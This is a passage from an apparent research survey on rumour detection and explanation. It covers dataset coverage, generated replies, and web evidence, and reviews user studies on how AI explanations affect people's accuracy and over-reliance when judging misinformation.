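An evidence graph is only as good as the available evidence, and for a new rumour there may be none. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Reliable sources would probably report this if it were true, but because it is false, nobody had a reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production would spare the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used an oil taken from sharks.

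Glockner and colleagues examined how Snopes and PolitiFact had refuted 75 misleading claims. The fact-checkers used evidence that contradicted the claim directly in only 20 cases. In 49, they had to know what the claim was based on, such as a satirical article or a misread law, and show that this basis didn't support it. An automatic system that searches only for text about the claim will often miss the connection between the claim and its basis.

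Test data can hide this problem when it includes evidence that appeared only after a fact-check. In MultiFC, a large collection of fact-checked claims, Glockner and colleagues found such leaked evidence for 69.7% of the 16,244 misleading claims. They trained a model on the PolitiFact claims in the collection. It was right about 59% of the time when a claim had leaked evidence, and about 26% of the time when they detected none.

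G-Defense's datasets are filtered to guard against this, but they still don't represent the first hours of a rumour. Snopes may publish a fact-check days after a claim begins to circulate, and the RAWFC claims have an average of 21 reports each. Every claim in both datasets has at least one report, so the tests don't cover claims for which a search finds nothing. G-Defense also has no "unverified" label. Its "half true" label means that part of a claim is right, not that nobody knows yet. Checking a claim costs only about $0.004, but the team considers the system better suited to careful checking than to real-time use.

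### The case for social context in the first hours

When the Riverside post appears, its social graph already contains the four-day-old account and the link to the old article. Reply A's request for a source may arrive minutes later. This evidence can show that the post gives no good reason to think the water is poisoned, but it doesn't establish whether the water is safe.

The link to the article is especially useful because it shows what the claim is based on, which is what the fact-checkers in Glockner and colleagues' study usually needed to know. A reader who sees the post beside the article's date can tell that the article doesn't support a claim about today's water. G-Defense receives only the claim's text and a set of reports, so it might retrieve the same article and use it as evidence that the water is poisoned, because the article describes contamination in Riverside.

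Replies are less helpful at this stage, because users tend to support a rumour until someone debunks it. An early explanation based on social context should therefore justify "unverified", and a verdict of "true" or "false" should wait for direct evidence. A system could combine social context with direct evidence, and researchers can test this on PHEMEPlus, which adds web evidence to the PHEME threads. Once the water company publishes its results, an explanation should cite them, and the age of the account will hardly matter.

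## Rumours with too little social context to explain

The Riverside post has three replies. Many posts that start a rumour have none, at least at first, so a system can summarise or highlight only the post itself. Coverage, the share of rumours a system can explain, would show how often this happens. Most papers on explanation don't report coverage, but some give enough figures to estimate it roughly.

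### How many threads the tests left out

Bilal and colleagues tested their reply summaries on 1,233 of 2,107 PHEME threads, or 59%. They required at least ten posts, most of which still had to contain text once links and user names were gone. The Riverside thread has four posts, so it would not have qualified. (Other work on the same five events counts 1,972 rumour threads, which would make the share 63%.)

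| Work | Collection | Threads kept | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilal and colleagues, reply summaries | PHEME, rumours from five events | 1,233 | 2,107 | 59% |
| Chin and colleagues, tests of graph structure | PHEME, all threads | 1,799 | 6,425 | 28% |
| Chin and colleagues, tests of graph structure | Twitter15 and Twitter16 | 1,294 | 2,308 | 56% |
| DCE-RD, counterfactual subgraphs | MC-Fake | 8,347 | 28,334 | 29% |

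The researchers studied only these shares, but their methods can also process shorter threads. The summariser would accept a thread of nine posts, and the attribution method that Chin and colleagues used can score a thread of any size. Chin and colleagues sensibly dropped graphs with fewer than 20 nodes, because they compared the top quarter of posts for each label, which in a four-post thread is a single post. But the tests don't show how well the methods work on short threads.

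A system tested only on long threads can score well but explain only a small share of all rumours. Suppose 1,000 rumours circulate in a month. System A is tested only on the 200 with long threads and explains 90% of them well, or 180 rumours. System B is tested on all 1,000 and explains 40% well, or 400 rumours, which is more than twice as many as system A despite the lower score.

ChatGPT rated 77% of the tested reply summaries as informative, which is about 950 threads, or 45% of the 2,107. If every summary of an untested thread had also been informative, the share would be 87%, so the true figure lies between 45% and 87%. It is probably nearer the lower end, since short threads have fewer replies to summarise. Summaries were informative and also pointed to the detector's verdict in 30% of the tested threads, or 18% of the total.

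One could defend these exclusions by arguing that long threads matter more because more people see them. *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Reinforcement Learning-based Key Propagation Graph Generator* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Weibo collection, Weibo22, that supports this argument. Its threads average 230 posts, but the median is seven and the largest has 30,791. The smaller half of the threads therefore contains at most about 1.5% of the posts, so a system that ignored that half would still cover almost all the activity.

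But a rule that requires ten posts delays the explanation even for rumours whose threads grow large, and some readers may have passed the rumour on before the tenth post arrives. Researchers could report both the share of rumours explained and the share of all posts that belong to those rumours' threads, measuring each at 20 minutes, an hour and a day after the source post.

Counting threads can also understate the coverage a system could achieve, because several threads may be about the same story. PHEME's 138 threads about the Bern art collection contain 41 replies in total, so most have none. A system that first grouped the threads by claim could use replies from one thread to explain another.

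### Wide threads with little conversation

Even a thread with dozens of replies may contain little discussion. Cui and Jia measured the depth of reply trees in four labelled collections and two much larger unlabelled ones, UWeibo and UTwitter, which have more than 200,000 threads each.

| Collection | Average replies | Direct replies to the source | Replies more than two levels down |
|---|---|---|---|
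| Weibo | 803.5 | 65% | 14% |
| DRWeibo | 61.8 | 78% | 5% |
| Twitter15 | 50.2 | 71% | 17% |
| Twitter16 | 49.1 | 64% | 24% |
| UWeibo | 50.5 | 72% | 8% |
| UTwitter | 82.5 | 59% | 15% |

In the labelled collections, only 6% to 11% of direct replies received an answer. An average UWeibo thread has about 36 direct replies, and only four of them are answered. Exchanges like the one in the Riverside thread, where reply C answers reply A's question, are uncommon, so an explanation that depends on who answered whom will have few of them to use. All six collections consist of popular posts, and ordinary threads probably have even fewer exchanges.

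Cui and Jia attribute the pattern to users' habit of answering the source post and to platforms that sort replies by popularity. They also deleted increasing shares of the unanswered direct replies and ran BiGCN, one of the detectors from the earlier tests, on what remained. Its accuracy stayed steady or rose slightly. This suggests that those replies contribute little to the verdict, so listing many of them would add little to an explanation.

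### Posts that have disappeared

Thread size also depends on which copy of a collection researchers use. The original Twitter15 has an average of 223 posts per thread and a minimum of 55. For the same 1,490 threads, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 28, a median of 16 and a minimum of one. They attribute the difference to deleted tweets and deactivated accounts. Deletion may not explain the whole gap, because the original count probably includes retweets, which add no text. A ten-post minimum would keep every thread in the original but not in the later copy, so coverage figures are comparable only if they come from the same copy.

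Chin and colleagues could not obtain the raw Twitter15 and Twitter16 tweets because Twitter had deleted most of them. They used an older processed version that represents each post by its words from a 5,000-word vocabulary. A detector can learn from this data, but a reader can't check a highlighted post without its original wording. The team relied on PHEME for its closer analysis partly for this reason, and partly because the processing was unclear and the vocabulary could have leaked test-set information into training.

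The older Weibo collection has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues could not recover all the original comments and author details that some of the detectors in their comparison needed, because so many accounts and posts had disappeared. They collected Weibo22 through Weibo's data interface instead. Researchers without this access can't replace a decaying collection with a new one.

Deletion can also bias a test. If users tend to delete false posts after someone debunks them, the false rumours that remain will be those whose authors stood by them, and the replies to these rumours may differ from the replies that were lost. In a working system, an explanation may also cite a reply that is gone by the time a reader looks for it.

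### New kinds of rumour

The similar-rumour method needs no replies, but it may find no past case above its similarity threshold for the first rumours about, for example, a new virus. Lowering the threshold to zero raises coverage to 100%, but many of the matches are then useless. A coverage figure therefore means little without the threshold and some evidence that people find the weakest permitted matches usable. Overall coverage can also be high when the system fails on the rumours that matter most. If it finds examples for all of 950 familiar rumours and none of 50 about a new event that people are asking about, its overall coverage is 95% but its coverage of the new event is zero.

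Once the detector has labelled a few rumours of the new kind, they enter the store and fill the gap. But if the detector mislabelled a genuine warning among them, that warning may be the only example available when the detector repeats the mistake.

### Generating the missing replies

Zhang and colleagues try to make up for missing context by generating artificial replies. (The first author of DCE-RD is a different Zhang.) Their system, KPG, consists of a generator and a selector. When a thread has too few posts to choose from, the generator produces new replies using patterns learned from pairs of real posts and responses. The selector then builds a smaller "key" graph one post at a time, choosing those it predicts will improve the verdict.

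An existing detector guides the training. The generator's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is multiplied by

e^−(score for the correct label with generated content − score with the original content)

If the generated content raises the correct label's score from 0.6 to 0.7, the factor is e^−0.1, or about 0.90. If it lowers the score to 0.5, the factor is about 1.11, so training applies a stronger correction.

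KPG was more accurate than all the detectors in the comparison.

| Collection | KPG | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| Twitter16 | 0.889 | 0.870 |
| PHEME (rumour or non-rumour) | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Weibo22 | 0.949 | 0.918 |

Without the generator, accuracy fell to 0.880 on Twitter15 and 0.861 on Twitter16. On Twitter16, KPG was more accurate with only the first 20 minutes of each thread than TrustRD, one of its strongest competitors, was with the whole thread. These are good results for early detection, but the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for small threads, which the generator is meant to help. With the source post alone, KPG scored 0.832 on Twitter16, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on replies, real or artificial.

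Artificial replies are a poor substitute for real ones in an explanation. The generator works from its training and the posts already in the thread, so it can't supply new evidence about the town's water. If the Riverside post had no replies, KPG might add one that resembles a request for a source. Showing this reply to readers would suggest that someone had publicly questioned the post when nobody had. But if the reply affected the verdict, leaving it out would make the explanation unfaithful.

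Artificial replies could outnumber real ones. The best setting for Twitter16 allowed up to 104 additions to the key graph, but half of the threads have 13 posts or fewer. If the selector reached that limit on one of those threads, it would have to add about 90 artificial posts. KPG also links a selected post directly to the source when the post it replied to is not in the key graph. A drawing of the key graph could therefore show replies and links that never existed.

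### Too much context

Large threads cause a different problem. In *Moderation Matters*, Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 rumours from Twitter and Weibo together with their comments. The model did best on rumours with a moderate number of comments, and its accuracy dropped sharply on those with very many. The team blames redundant text, which makes important clues harder for a language model to find.

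The test has two weaknesses. The groups contain different rumours, and rumours that attract thousands of comments may be harder to judge for other reasons. The team also cut off any input that exceeded the model's limit, so some of the drop could come from missing comments rather than excess ones. Giving the model the same thread at several lengths would separate these effects. GPT-3.5 is also old, and the best amount of context for current models may be much larger.

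Zeng and colleagues propose to trim each thread before a language model judges and explains it. The system keeps the posts that a graph network scores highest. It separately selects direct replies, discarding English ones with fewer than five words and keeping those with the highest entropy, a measure of how varied their words are. This favours long comments. If each word occurs once and entropy is calculated from the comment's word frequencies, a six-word comment scores 2.6 bits and a twelve-word one scores 3.6.

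Trimming can remove posts that an explanation needs. If reply A in the Riverside thread reads "Source, please?", the word filter discards it, although a request for a source is better evidence for "unverified" than many longer comments. When the graph-based selection drops a post but keeps an answer to it, the system attaches the answer to the post one level up. Reply C would then look like a direct response to the rumour, and a reader would not learn that someone had asked for evidence first.

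### Adding evidence from the web

A search engine can find evidence for a post that has no replies. In *PHEMEPlus*, Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues (2022) added web articles to PHEME's 1,972 rumour threads about five events. They searched Google for the text of each rumour tweet and restricted the results by date to exclude later debunkings. They found at least one article for all but two threads.

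That is 99.9% coverage if any article counts, but an article on the right topic may contain no evidence about the claim. In the paper's own example, a tweet reports that the suspects in the Charlie Hebdo attack have taken a hostage in a town north-east of Paris. The query asks for pages from before 9 January 2015, the day the siege began. Such pages could describe the attack and the manhunt, but not confirm that there was a hostage. (The paper elsewhere describes the cut-off as including the day of the tweet, which would allow some same-day reports.)

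The team compared three kinds of query and found that searching for the nearly complete tweet worked slightly better than shortening it to key words or phrases. But they scored the queries by how closely the pages found resembled the tweet or the links in its replies, not by whether those pages helped to establish the truth.

To test the evidence, Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues picked five sentences from the articles for each tweet and trained two language models, BERT and the related RoBERTa, to label rumours true, false or unverified. The table shows F1 averaged over the three labels.

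| Model | Tweet only | Evidence only | Tweet and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.338 | 0.295 | 0.345 |
| RoBERTa | 0.331 | 0.301 | 0.421 |

Evidence helped RoBERTa considerably but BERT hardly at all. RoBERTa's largest gain was on false rumours, where F1 rose from 0.211 to 0.384, perhaps because the model could detect a conflict between the tweet and the articles. On the Ottawa shooting, however, evidence lowered RoBERTa's score from 0.420 to 0.368.

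A third model, which estimates whether each sentence supports or contradicts the tweet, has a published score of 0.405. This appears to be an average over the five events, while the other models' scores are averages over the three labels. The choice of average changes the third model's ranking. It scores 0.305 when averaged over labels, which is below RoBERTa without any evidence, but it beats RoBERTa with evidence by 0.405 to 0.317 when both are averaged over events.

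None of these models used the replies, so the experiment doesn't show how much web evidence adds to social context. As a rough comparison, the detector behind the reply summaries scored 0.434 on the same events with replies and no web evidence, close to RoBERTa's 0.421 with web evidence and no replies. The two sources also seem to provide different material. Replies linked to 601 pages and the searches found 3,817, but only about 100 pages appeared in both. Links in replies are one-sided, however. Among replies with stance labels, 33% of those supporting the rumour contained a link, compared with 8% of those denying it.

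Bilal and colleagues plan to add PHEMEPlus evidence to their summaries, which could extend explanations to threads that are now too short. Some posts will still have no replies and no relevant articles. That absence can explain an "unverified" verdict, as in "The post gives no source, and a search found no reports of contamination this week." This explanation would be faithful only if the detector had used the search results, and it could not justify a verdict of "false".

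## Whether explanations help people judge rumours

Coverage matters only if explanations help readers. Few designers of rumour explanations have tested this with readers, and many have relied on utility scores or on language models as judges. An experiment with readers can measure at least four things. Accuracy is how often people correctly judge whether a claim is true. Confidence is how sure they are of their judgements, and it can rise when accuracy doesn't. Perceived usefulness is how helpful people say an explanation was. Over-reliance is accepting a system's answer when it is wrong.

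*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of explanations based on wording with those based on social context, from two experiments with a total of 444 people.

### What the participants read

Gong and colleagues used claims that PolitiFact had rated true or false, and left out those with ratings in between. For each claim, the language model GPT-4o wrote two explanations of two or three sentences each. The content explanation covered only the claim's wording and sentence structure. The social explanation covered the speaker's name, job, party and record of accuracy, and the setting in which they made the claim.

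One true claim was that no city in New York State could quarantine itself without state approval. The content explanation suggested that the claim was false because it used the absolute word "no" and passive phrasing. The social explanation suggested that it was true because the speaker, Governor Andrew Cuomo, would be expected to know the rules and was talking at a news conference.

This is a narrow form of social context. The data had no replies, shares or retweets, so the explanations couldn't show how a claim had spread, and they didn't include similar past rumours. For the Riverside post, a content explanation could include the words "poisoned" and "hiding". A social explanation could include the account's age, four days, but not a job title, party or PolitiFact record, because an anonymous account has none of these. The results therefore apply better to politicians' statements than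 to rumours from unknown accounts.

Participants didn't see a verdict either, because Gong and colleagues worried that people would simply accept it. Leaving out the verdict makes it easier to isolate the effect of the explanations, but real systems usually show the two together. The experiments therefore can't measure how often people would accept a wrong verdict because a persuasive explanation came with it.

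### Study 1: claims about COVID-19

In the first experiment, 213 US residents each judged eight claims about COVID-19. Those in the explanation groups judged each claim before and after reading its explanation. Gong and colleagues kept only participants who passed a check that they had read the explanations, so the results may not apply to someone scrolling quickly through a feed.

The table shows each group's average scores. The weighted score combines accuracy with confidence.

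| Explanation | People | Accuracy | Weighted score | Perceived usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 58% | 41 | not asked |
| Content only | 40 | 73% | 60 | 4.39 |
| Social only | 43 | 71% | 67 | 4.55 |
| Both, agreeing | 41 | 85% | 83 | 5.74 |
| Both, conflicting | 45 | 61% | 44 | 4.84 |

People given either kind of explanation were more accurate than people given none, and the difference between the two kinds was not significant. The group given agreeing explanations did best, while the group given conflicting explanations did no better than the control group, within the margin of error.

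People nevertheless rated conflicting explanations as more useful than either kind alone. Gong and colleagues suspected confirmation bias, since a reader who sees both can always find one that supports what they already think. But people who saw both were not significantly more likely than the others to keep their first answer, and their confidence didn't rise more.

The difference in ratings may also be weaker than the paper suggests. It reports p-values below 0.001 for the comparison with content explanations and of 0.027 for that with social ones. A rough check using the printed averages, spreads and group sizes gives about 0.10 and 0.28, which are not significant. The main differences in accuracy remain significant under the same check. A safer conclusion is that people found conflicting explanations about as useful as single ones, even though their accuracy was at least ten percentage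 points lower with conflicting explanations. Asking users whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out whether it helps them.

Gong and colleagues recorded participants' answers before they read an explanation but don't report how accurate those first answers were. Participants in all groups were generally reluctant to change their answers after reading an explanation, and the rate of change did not differ significantly between groups. But if the group with agreeing explanations started at the control group's 58% accuracy, its members had to change at least 27 of every 100 answers to reach 85%. If they changed fewer, they must have been more accurate than the control group before they read anything.

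One group may have started with an advantage because the groups judged different claims. Each claim had a single pair of explanations, which either agreed or conflicted, and the claims with agreeing pairs may have been easier. The paper's description of the claims is also puzzling. It mentions a final set of 24, half of them about COVID-19, but 12 claims are too few to supply eight with agreeing explanations and another eight with conflicting ones.

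### How often the agreeing explanations were right

If two explanations disagree about whether a claim is true, exactly one of them is right, but if they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The group with agreeing explanations may have done well because its explanations were usually right, not because agreement itself helped. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare agreeing pairs that were right with those that were wrong. Gong and colleagues don't report how many of each their participants saw.

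A footnote suggests that many agreeing pairs were wrong. GPT-4o also gave a verdict on each claim after considering both explanations. These verdicts were right for 44% of the claims with agreeing explanations and 87% of those with conflicting ones. By the paper's definition, agreeing explanations both support the verdict, so 56% of the agreeing pairs pointed to the wrong answer. Someone who always followed them would be right 44% of the time, which is worse than the control group. (The two figures don't seem to have been swapped by mistake. Given how common each type of pair was, they imply an overall accuracy of 69% as printed and 62% if swapped, and the paper reports 67%.)

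But these figures describe the larger pool of claims from which the team drew the ones in the experiment. The appendix prints four claims from the experiments with their explanations. Three have agreeing explanations, and all three pairs are right:

- They suggest that a claim about athletes "dropping dead on the field" after COVID-19 vaccination is false.
- They support Mitt Romney's true claim that his firm helped to start an early childhood learning company.
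- They suggest that a claim about fines for small businesses in Barack Obama's plan is false.

Three agreeing pairs picked at random from a pool where 44% were right would all be right only about 8% of the time. However, researchers often choose clear examples for an appendix.

The participants' scores are a better clue. The 41 people with agreeing explanations averaged 85.06% accuracy, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5.02. Each person judged eight claims, and only one set of scores fits both numbers: 33 people got seven right, eight people got six right and nobody got all eight. If people had made their mistakes independently, about 11 would have had a perfect score.

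The most likely reason for such uniform scores is that nearly everyone got the same claim wrong. The explanations may have been right for seven claims and wrong for the eighth, so that anyone who always followed them would score 87.5%. The eighth claim could also have been unusually hard, so the scores don't prove that its explanation was wrong. But they are hard to reconcile with explanations that were right only 44% of the time, unless people mostly ignored them.

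Agreement and correctness were therefore probably confounded in Study 1. The 85% may mainly show that people do well when they follow two explanations that are nearly always right. A system whose explanations agreed just as often but were right less often could make people less accurate. Gong and colleagues suggest designing systems to favour agreement, for example by rewriting one explanation to fit the final decision, though they warn this could make the AI look more certain than it should. If the decision were wrong, rewriting would also remove the only explanation that pointed to the right answer.

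### Study 2: one explanation after the other

In the second experiment, 231 people from the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk judged claims about either COVID-19 or politics. Those outside the control groups read one explanation, judged the claim, then read the other explanation and judged the claim again. Each saw some pairs of explanations that agreed and some that conflicted. The table shows their accuracy.

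| Explanations | COVID-19 | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 56% |
| Content, then agreeing social | 74% | 70% |
| Social, then agreeing content | 69% | 78% |
| Content, then conflicting social | 32% | 29% |
| Social, then conflicting content | 35% | 22% |

Accuracy was again higher with agreeing explanations, but the results for conflicting ones were much worse than in Study 1, with accuracy 12 to 34 percentage points below that of the control groups. Gong and colleagues conclude only that conflicting explanations "do not significantly improve detection accuracy". They left the control groups out of their statistical tests, so they did not test whether conflicting explanations reduced accuracy. The gaps are large enough that this seems likely, unless the claims with conflicting explanations happened to be much harder to judge.

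Study 1 may have avoided this because its participants gave their own answer before reading any explanation, which could have made them less willing to follow a wrong one. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different recruitment platforms.

Accuracy this far below 50% is strange when the only answers are true and false. One explanation in each conflicting pair was right, so people must have sided with the wrong one most of the time. A simple preference for the first or second explanation doesn't account for this. If everyone always followed the first, or always the second, they would judge each claim correctly in one order and wrongly in the other, so the accuracies for the two orders would add up to 100%. They add up to 67% for COVID-19 and 51% for politics.

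This reasoning assumes that both groups saw the same conflicting claims. If they did, the wrong explanations may just have been more persuasive. For example, a reader judging the true claim about quarantines might find the criticism of its wording more convincing than the governor's job title. The paper doesn't report results for individual claims, so it's unclear whether a few such cases caused most of the errors.

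Gong and colleagues also report that, for COVID-19, the order of the explanations affected the weighted score but had no significant effect on plain accuracy. The gap in weighted score between agreeing and conflicting pairs was 51 points when the social explanation came first and 8 when the content explanation came first. They suggest that details about a speaker encourage quick judgements based on authority, which later information can easily overturn, while analysing wording encourages more careful thought.

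That result depends heavily on one odd figure. For content explanations followed by agreeing social ones, the weighted score is 36.84, exactly half the plain accuracy of 73.68%. When the social explanation came first, the two scores were almost equal, at 69.07 and 68.84%. The exact halving could be a coincidence or a calculation error. There was no such order effect for political claims, so designers should wait for a replication before deciding which explanation to show first.

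Participants also described handling conflicting explanations. Some used whichever part supported their first impression, some compared the arguments, and a few felt stuck. One person believed a claim because of what they already knew, then became less confident after reading the AI's comment on its emotional language. Gong and colleagues see signs of critical thinking in such comments. But readers can think hard about weak evidence and still reach the wrong answer, as they usually did in this experiment.

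### Showing who spread a post

Other researchers have shown people information that is closer to the propagation graph. *Investigating Rumor Propagation with TwitterTrails* (Finn, Metaxas and Mustafaraj, 2014) presents a web tool that collects tweets about a story and shows where it started, when it surged and who spread it. The tool also calculates how sceptical the audience was, and its developers found that this scepticism correlated with the rumour's credibility. TwitterTrails is better suited to a journalist investigating a story than to someone deciding whether to share a post.

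*Tweet Trajectory and AMPS-based Contextual Cues can Help Users Identify Misinformation* (Zade, Woodruff and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler display for ordinary users. It shows the accounts of a tweet's author, someone who made the tweet popular and a friend who may have brought it into the user's feed. A card for each account summarises its last four weeks of activity, including its most frequent hashtags, the accounts it retweeted most and the websites it linked to. The team interviewed 21 people with different political views, using a tweet that each person had previously shared.

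The display made some participants more cautious. Several looked for someone with relevant expertise among the people who had spread the tweet. Others found unexpected activity on a friend's card and began to question their trust in that friend. One participant said having a stranger in the middle of the path "made me stop a little".

People can become more cautious without judging tweets more accurately, and the interviews didn't measure accuracy. Some reactions had little to do with whether a tweet was true. One participant supported the message of the Lincoln Project, a group of Republicans opposed to Donald Trump, but wouldn't share its posts because they didn't want a public association with it. Another said they would want to get away from an account that had retweeted the president five times. A display like this could help people avoid political opponents but not false claims.

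The paths were also partly invented. Zade and colleagues chose three popularisers, accounts with many followers, from the latest 100 retweeters, and picked the friend at random from five accounts with which the participant had recently interacted. Each participant then saw three versions of the path for the same tweet, each with a different populariser. This is reasonable for testing a design, but not for a working system. Gong and colleagues also warn that social explanations can expose private information, for example by revealing that people who share a post often engage with extremist content.

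Experiments have confirmed that people react to who shares a story and what others say about it. In one reported by Quartz, half of the participants said a story got the facts right when a public figure they trusted had shared it, compared with 35% when they didn't trust the sharer. Which news organisation published the story made little difference. In *Correcting What's True*, an experiment on health stories, two replies debunking a post reduced people's belief in it. People also tended to assume that someone who shared a story was endorsing it, even if the sharer wanted to debunk it.

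These effects can help or harm, depending on whether the sharers and repliers are right. Two confident but mistaken replies to a true warning about Riverside's water could presumably reduce belief in it too. A summary such as "most users doubt this" might then spread their mistake to readers who would not have opened the replies.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. Tang and Millet (2026), in *Examining the influence of social media cues and platform perceptions*, asked 271 people to judge real and fake posts while varying the credibility of the source and the amount of social endorsement. Participants judged 60% of posts to be real, and were right about 77% of the real ones but 57% of the fake ones. Suppose an explanation made everyone more sceptical, so that accuracy rose to 77% on fake posts and fell to 57% on real ones. With equal numbers of real and fake posts, overall accuracy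 would stay at 67%, but people would reject many more true warnings. Experiments should therefore report accuracy on real and fake posts separately.

### When readers accept a wrong answer

An AI's verdict can also influence people while they are reading other users' opinions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, ran three experiments with 40 health headlines, half of them true. Most headlines were hard to judge, and people without help were usually right only 50% to 60% of the time. Participants in the experiments saw earlier participants' decisions and the judgement of a supposed expert. Some also saw an AI label predicting whether the headline was true.

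In the first two experiments, the AI was always right. Its labels helped people tell true headlines from false ones and made them less willing to share false ones, whether or not the researchers told them that the expert's credentials were verified. The labels had the largest effect when the AI and the expert disagreed. In the third experiment, the AI was right 80% of the time for one group and 55% for another. People couldn't tell when it was wrong, so incorrect labels misled them.

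Part of the AI's influence came through other people, because later participants saw the judgements of earlier ones who had followed its labels. The same could happen with systems that use replies as evidence. If a platform labels the Riverside post false and users repeat the label in their replies, a later summary might report that most users doubt the claim. A reader could take the label and the summary as independent reasons to disbelieve it, when both came from the same detector. Lu and colleagues found that people did discount their peers' opinions slightly when most of those peers agreed with the AI.

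Explanations don't reliably protect people from wrong verdicts. *Show Me the Work* describes an earlier experiment that tested two of the main approaches to explaining rumour verdicts: highlighting the features behind a verdict and showing similar examples. Neither changed people's belief in a news story or their intention to share it, but both made people more likely to rely on the AI when it was wrong. In a second experiment, examples had no effect on people's accuracy. These results fit those of the insulin experiment described earlier in this report.

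Showing people evidence seems to be safer than showing them a conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several forms of AI help for people checking facts, using cases where the model was not very confident. Some forms led people to rely too much on the AI. These forms helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they didn't raise accuracy overall. Only one form, which showed search results and a list of evidence but no AI judgement, helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. When the AI's hidden judgement was wrong, people were about as accurate with this evidence (64.0%) as without it (61.5%).

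In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) examined how people use evidence when they also have an explanation. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents. The third group saw no explanation, only the verdict and percentage restated in words.

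All three groups named the evidence as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. People with explanations used the evidence less, but went back to it when an explanation seemed weak. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations rather than the evidence, so the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may also be the least likely to check it. Those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence.

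Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved accuracy, only that people valued it. The experiment also made the evidence unusually easy to read. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people asked a language model questions and clicked on its sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

In a pilot with five people, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true, with no time limit. The participants often concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI's verdict or explanation. The researchers therefore changed the question to whether people would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The new task suits a study of how people rely on AI, but the pilot suggests that an explanation of the verdict may add little when readers have time and good evidence.

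Extra information can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small group of people answered questions with help from ChatGPT and could then ask it follow-up questions. The follow-ups didn't make them more accurate, but some participants said they became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. A reader who sees five nearly identical debunked rumours beside the Riverside post might also be reassured by the repetition.

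### What professional fact-checkers want

Fact-checkers have different needs from casual readers, because they have to defend their verdicts in public. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and two colleagues interviewed ten professionals from five continents. Nine talked about being able to verify a system's output, and nine about making a fact-check replicable, so that someone else could follow the same steps and reach the same result.

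The fact-checkers wanted to know which sources a tool had searched, which search terms it had used, why it had treated a document as relevant and which passage supported the verdict. An attribution score for a reply would not satisfy them by itself. They also preferred primary sources, such as official records and original footage, to news reports. For the Riverside post, a useful explanation might give the account's creation date, link to the two-year-old article and list the searches that had found no recent test results. A fact-checker could check each of these in minutes and then phone the water company.

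Several interviewees disliked percentages as a measure of certainty. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare figure of 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the missing 30%, such as that a report came from a scientist with a history of retracted papers. Most of the systems covered here give no such reasons. Warren and colleagues' later experiment tested explanations of this type on the public.

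The interviewees disagreed about whether explanations had to be faithful to how the tool worked. Three wanted explanations that were easy to understand and pass on to readers, even if they weren't faithful. One of the three wanted clues to show the public why a video was probably manipulated, and accepted that the tool might have used something else. Another interviewee worried that a tool's account of its method might be made up, and said she would need to be very confident in the tool before using such an explanation. She had also tried to read a full technical account of one tool in a 20-page deep learning paper, but couldn't understand it.

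Both positions make sense because publishing checked clues is a different task from deciding whether to trust the detector on the next video. A fact-checker may do both on the same day, so a tool should make clear which kind of explanation it is giving.

These are stated preferences from ten people, and meeting them might not improve anyone's work. Results from the general public may also not apply to professionals. *Show Me the Work* describes another experiment in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped laypeople identify false information but did not help journalists.
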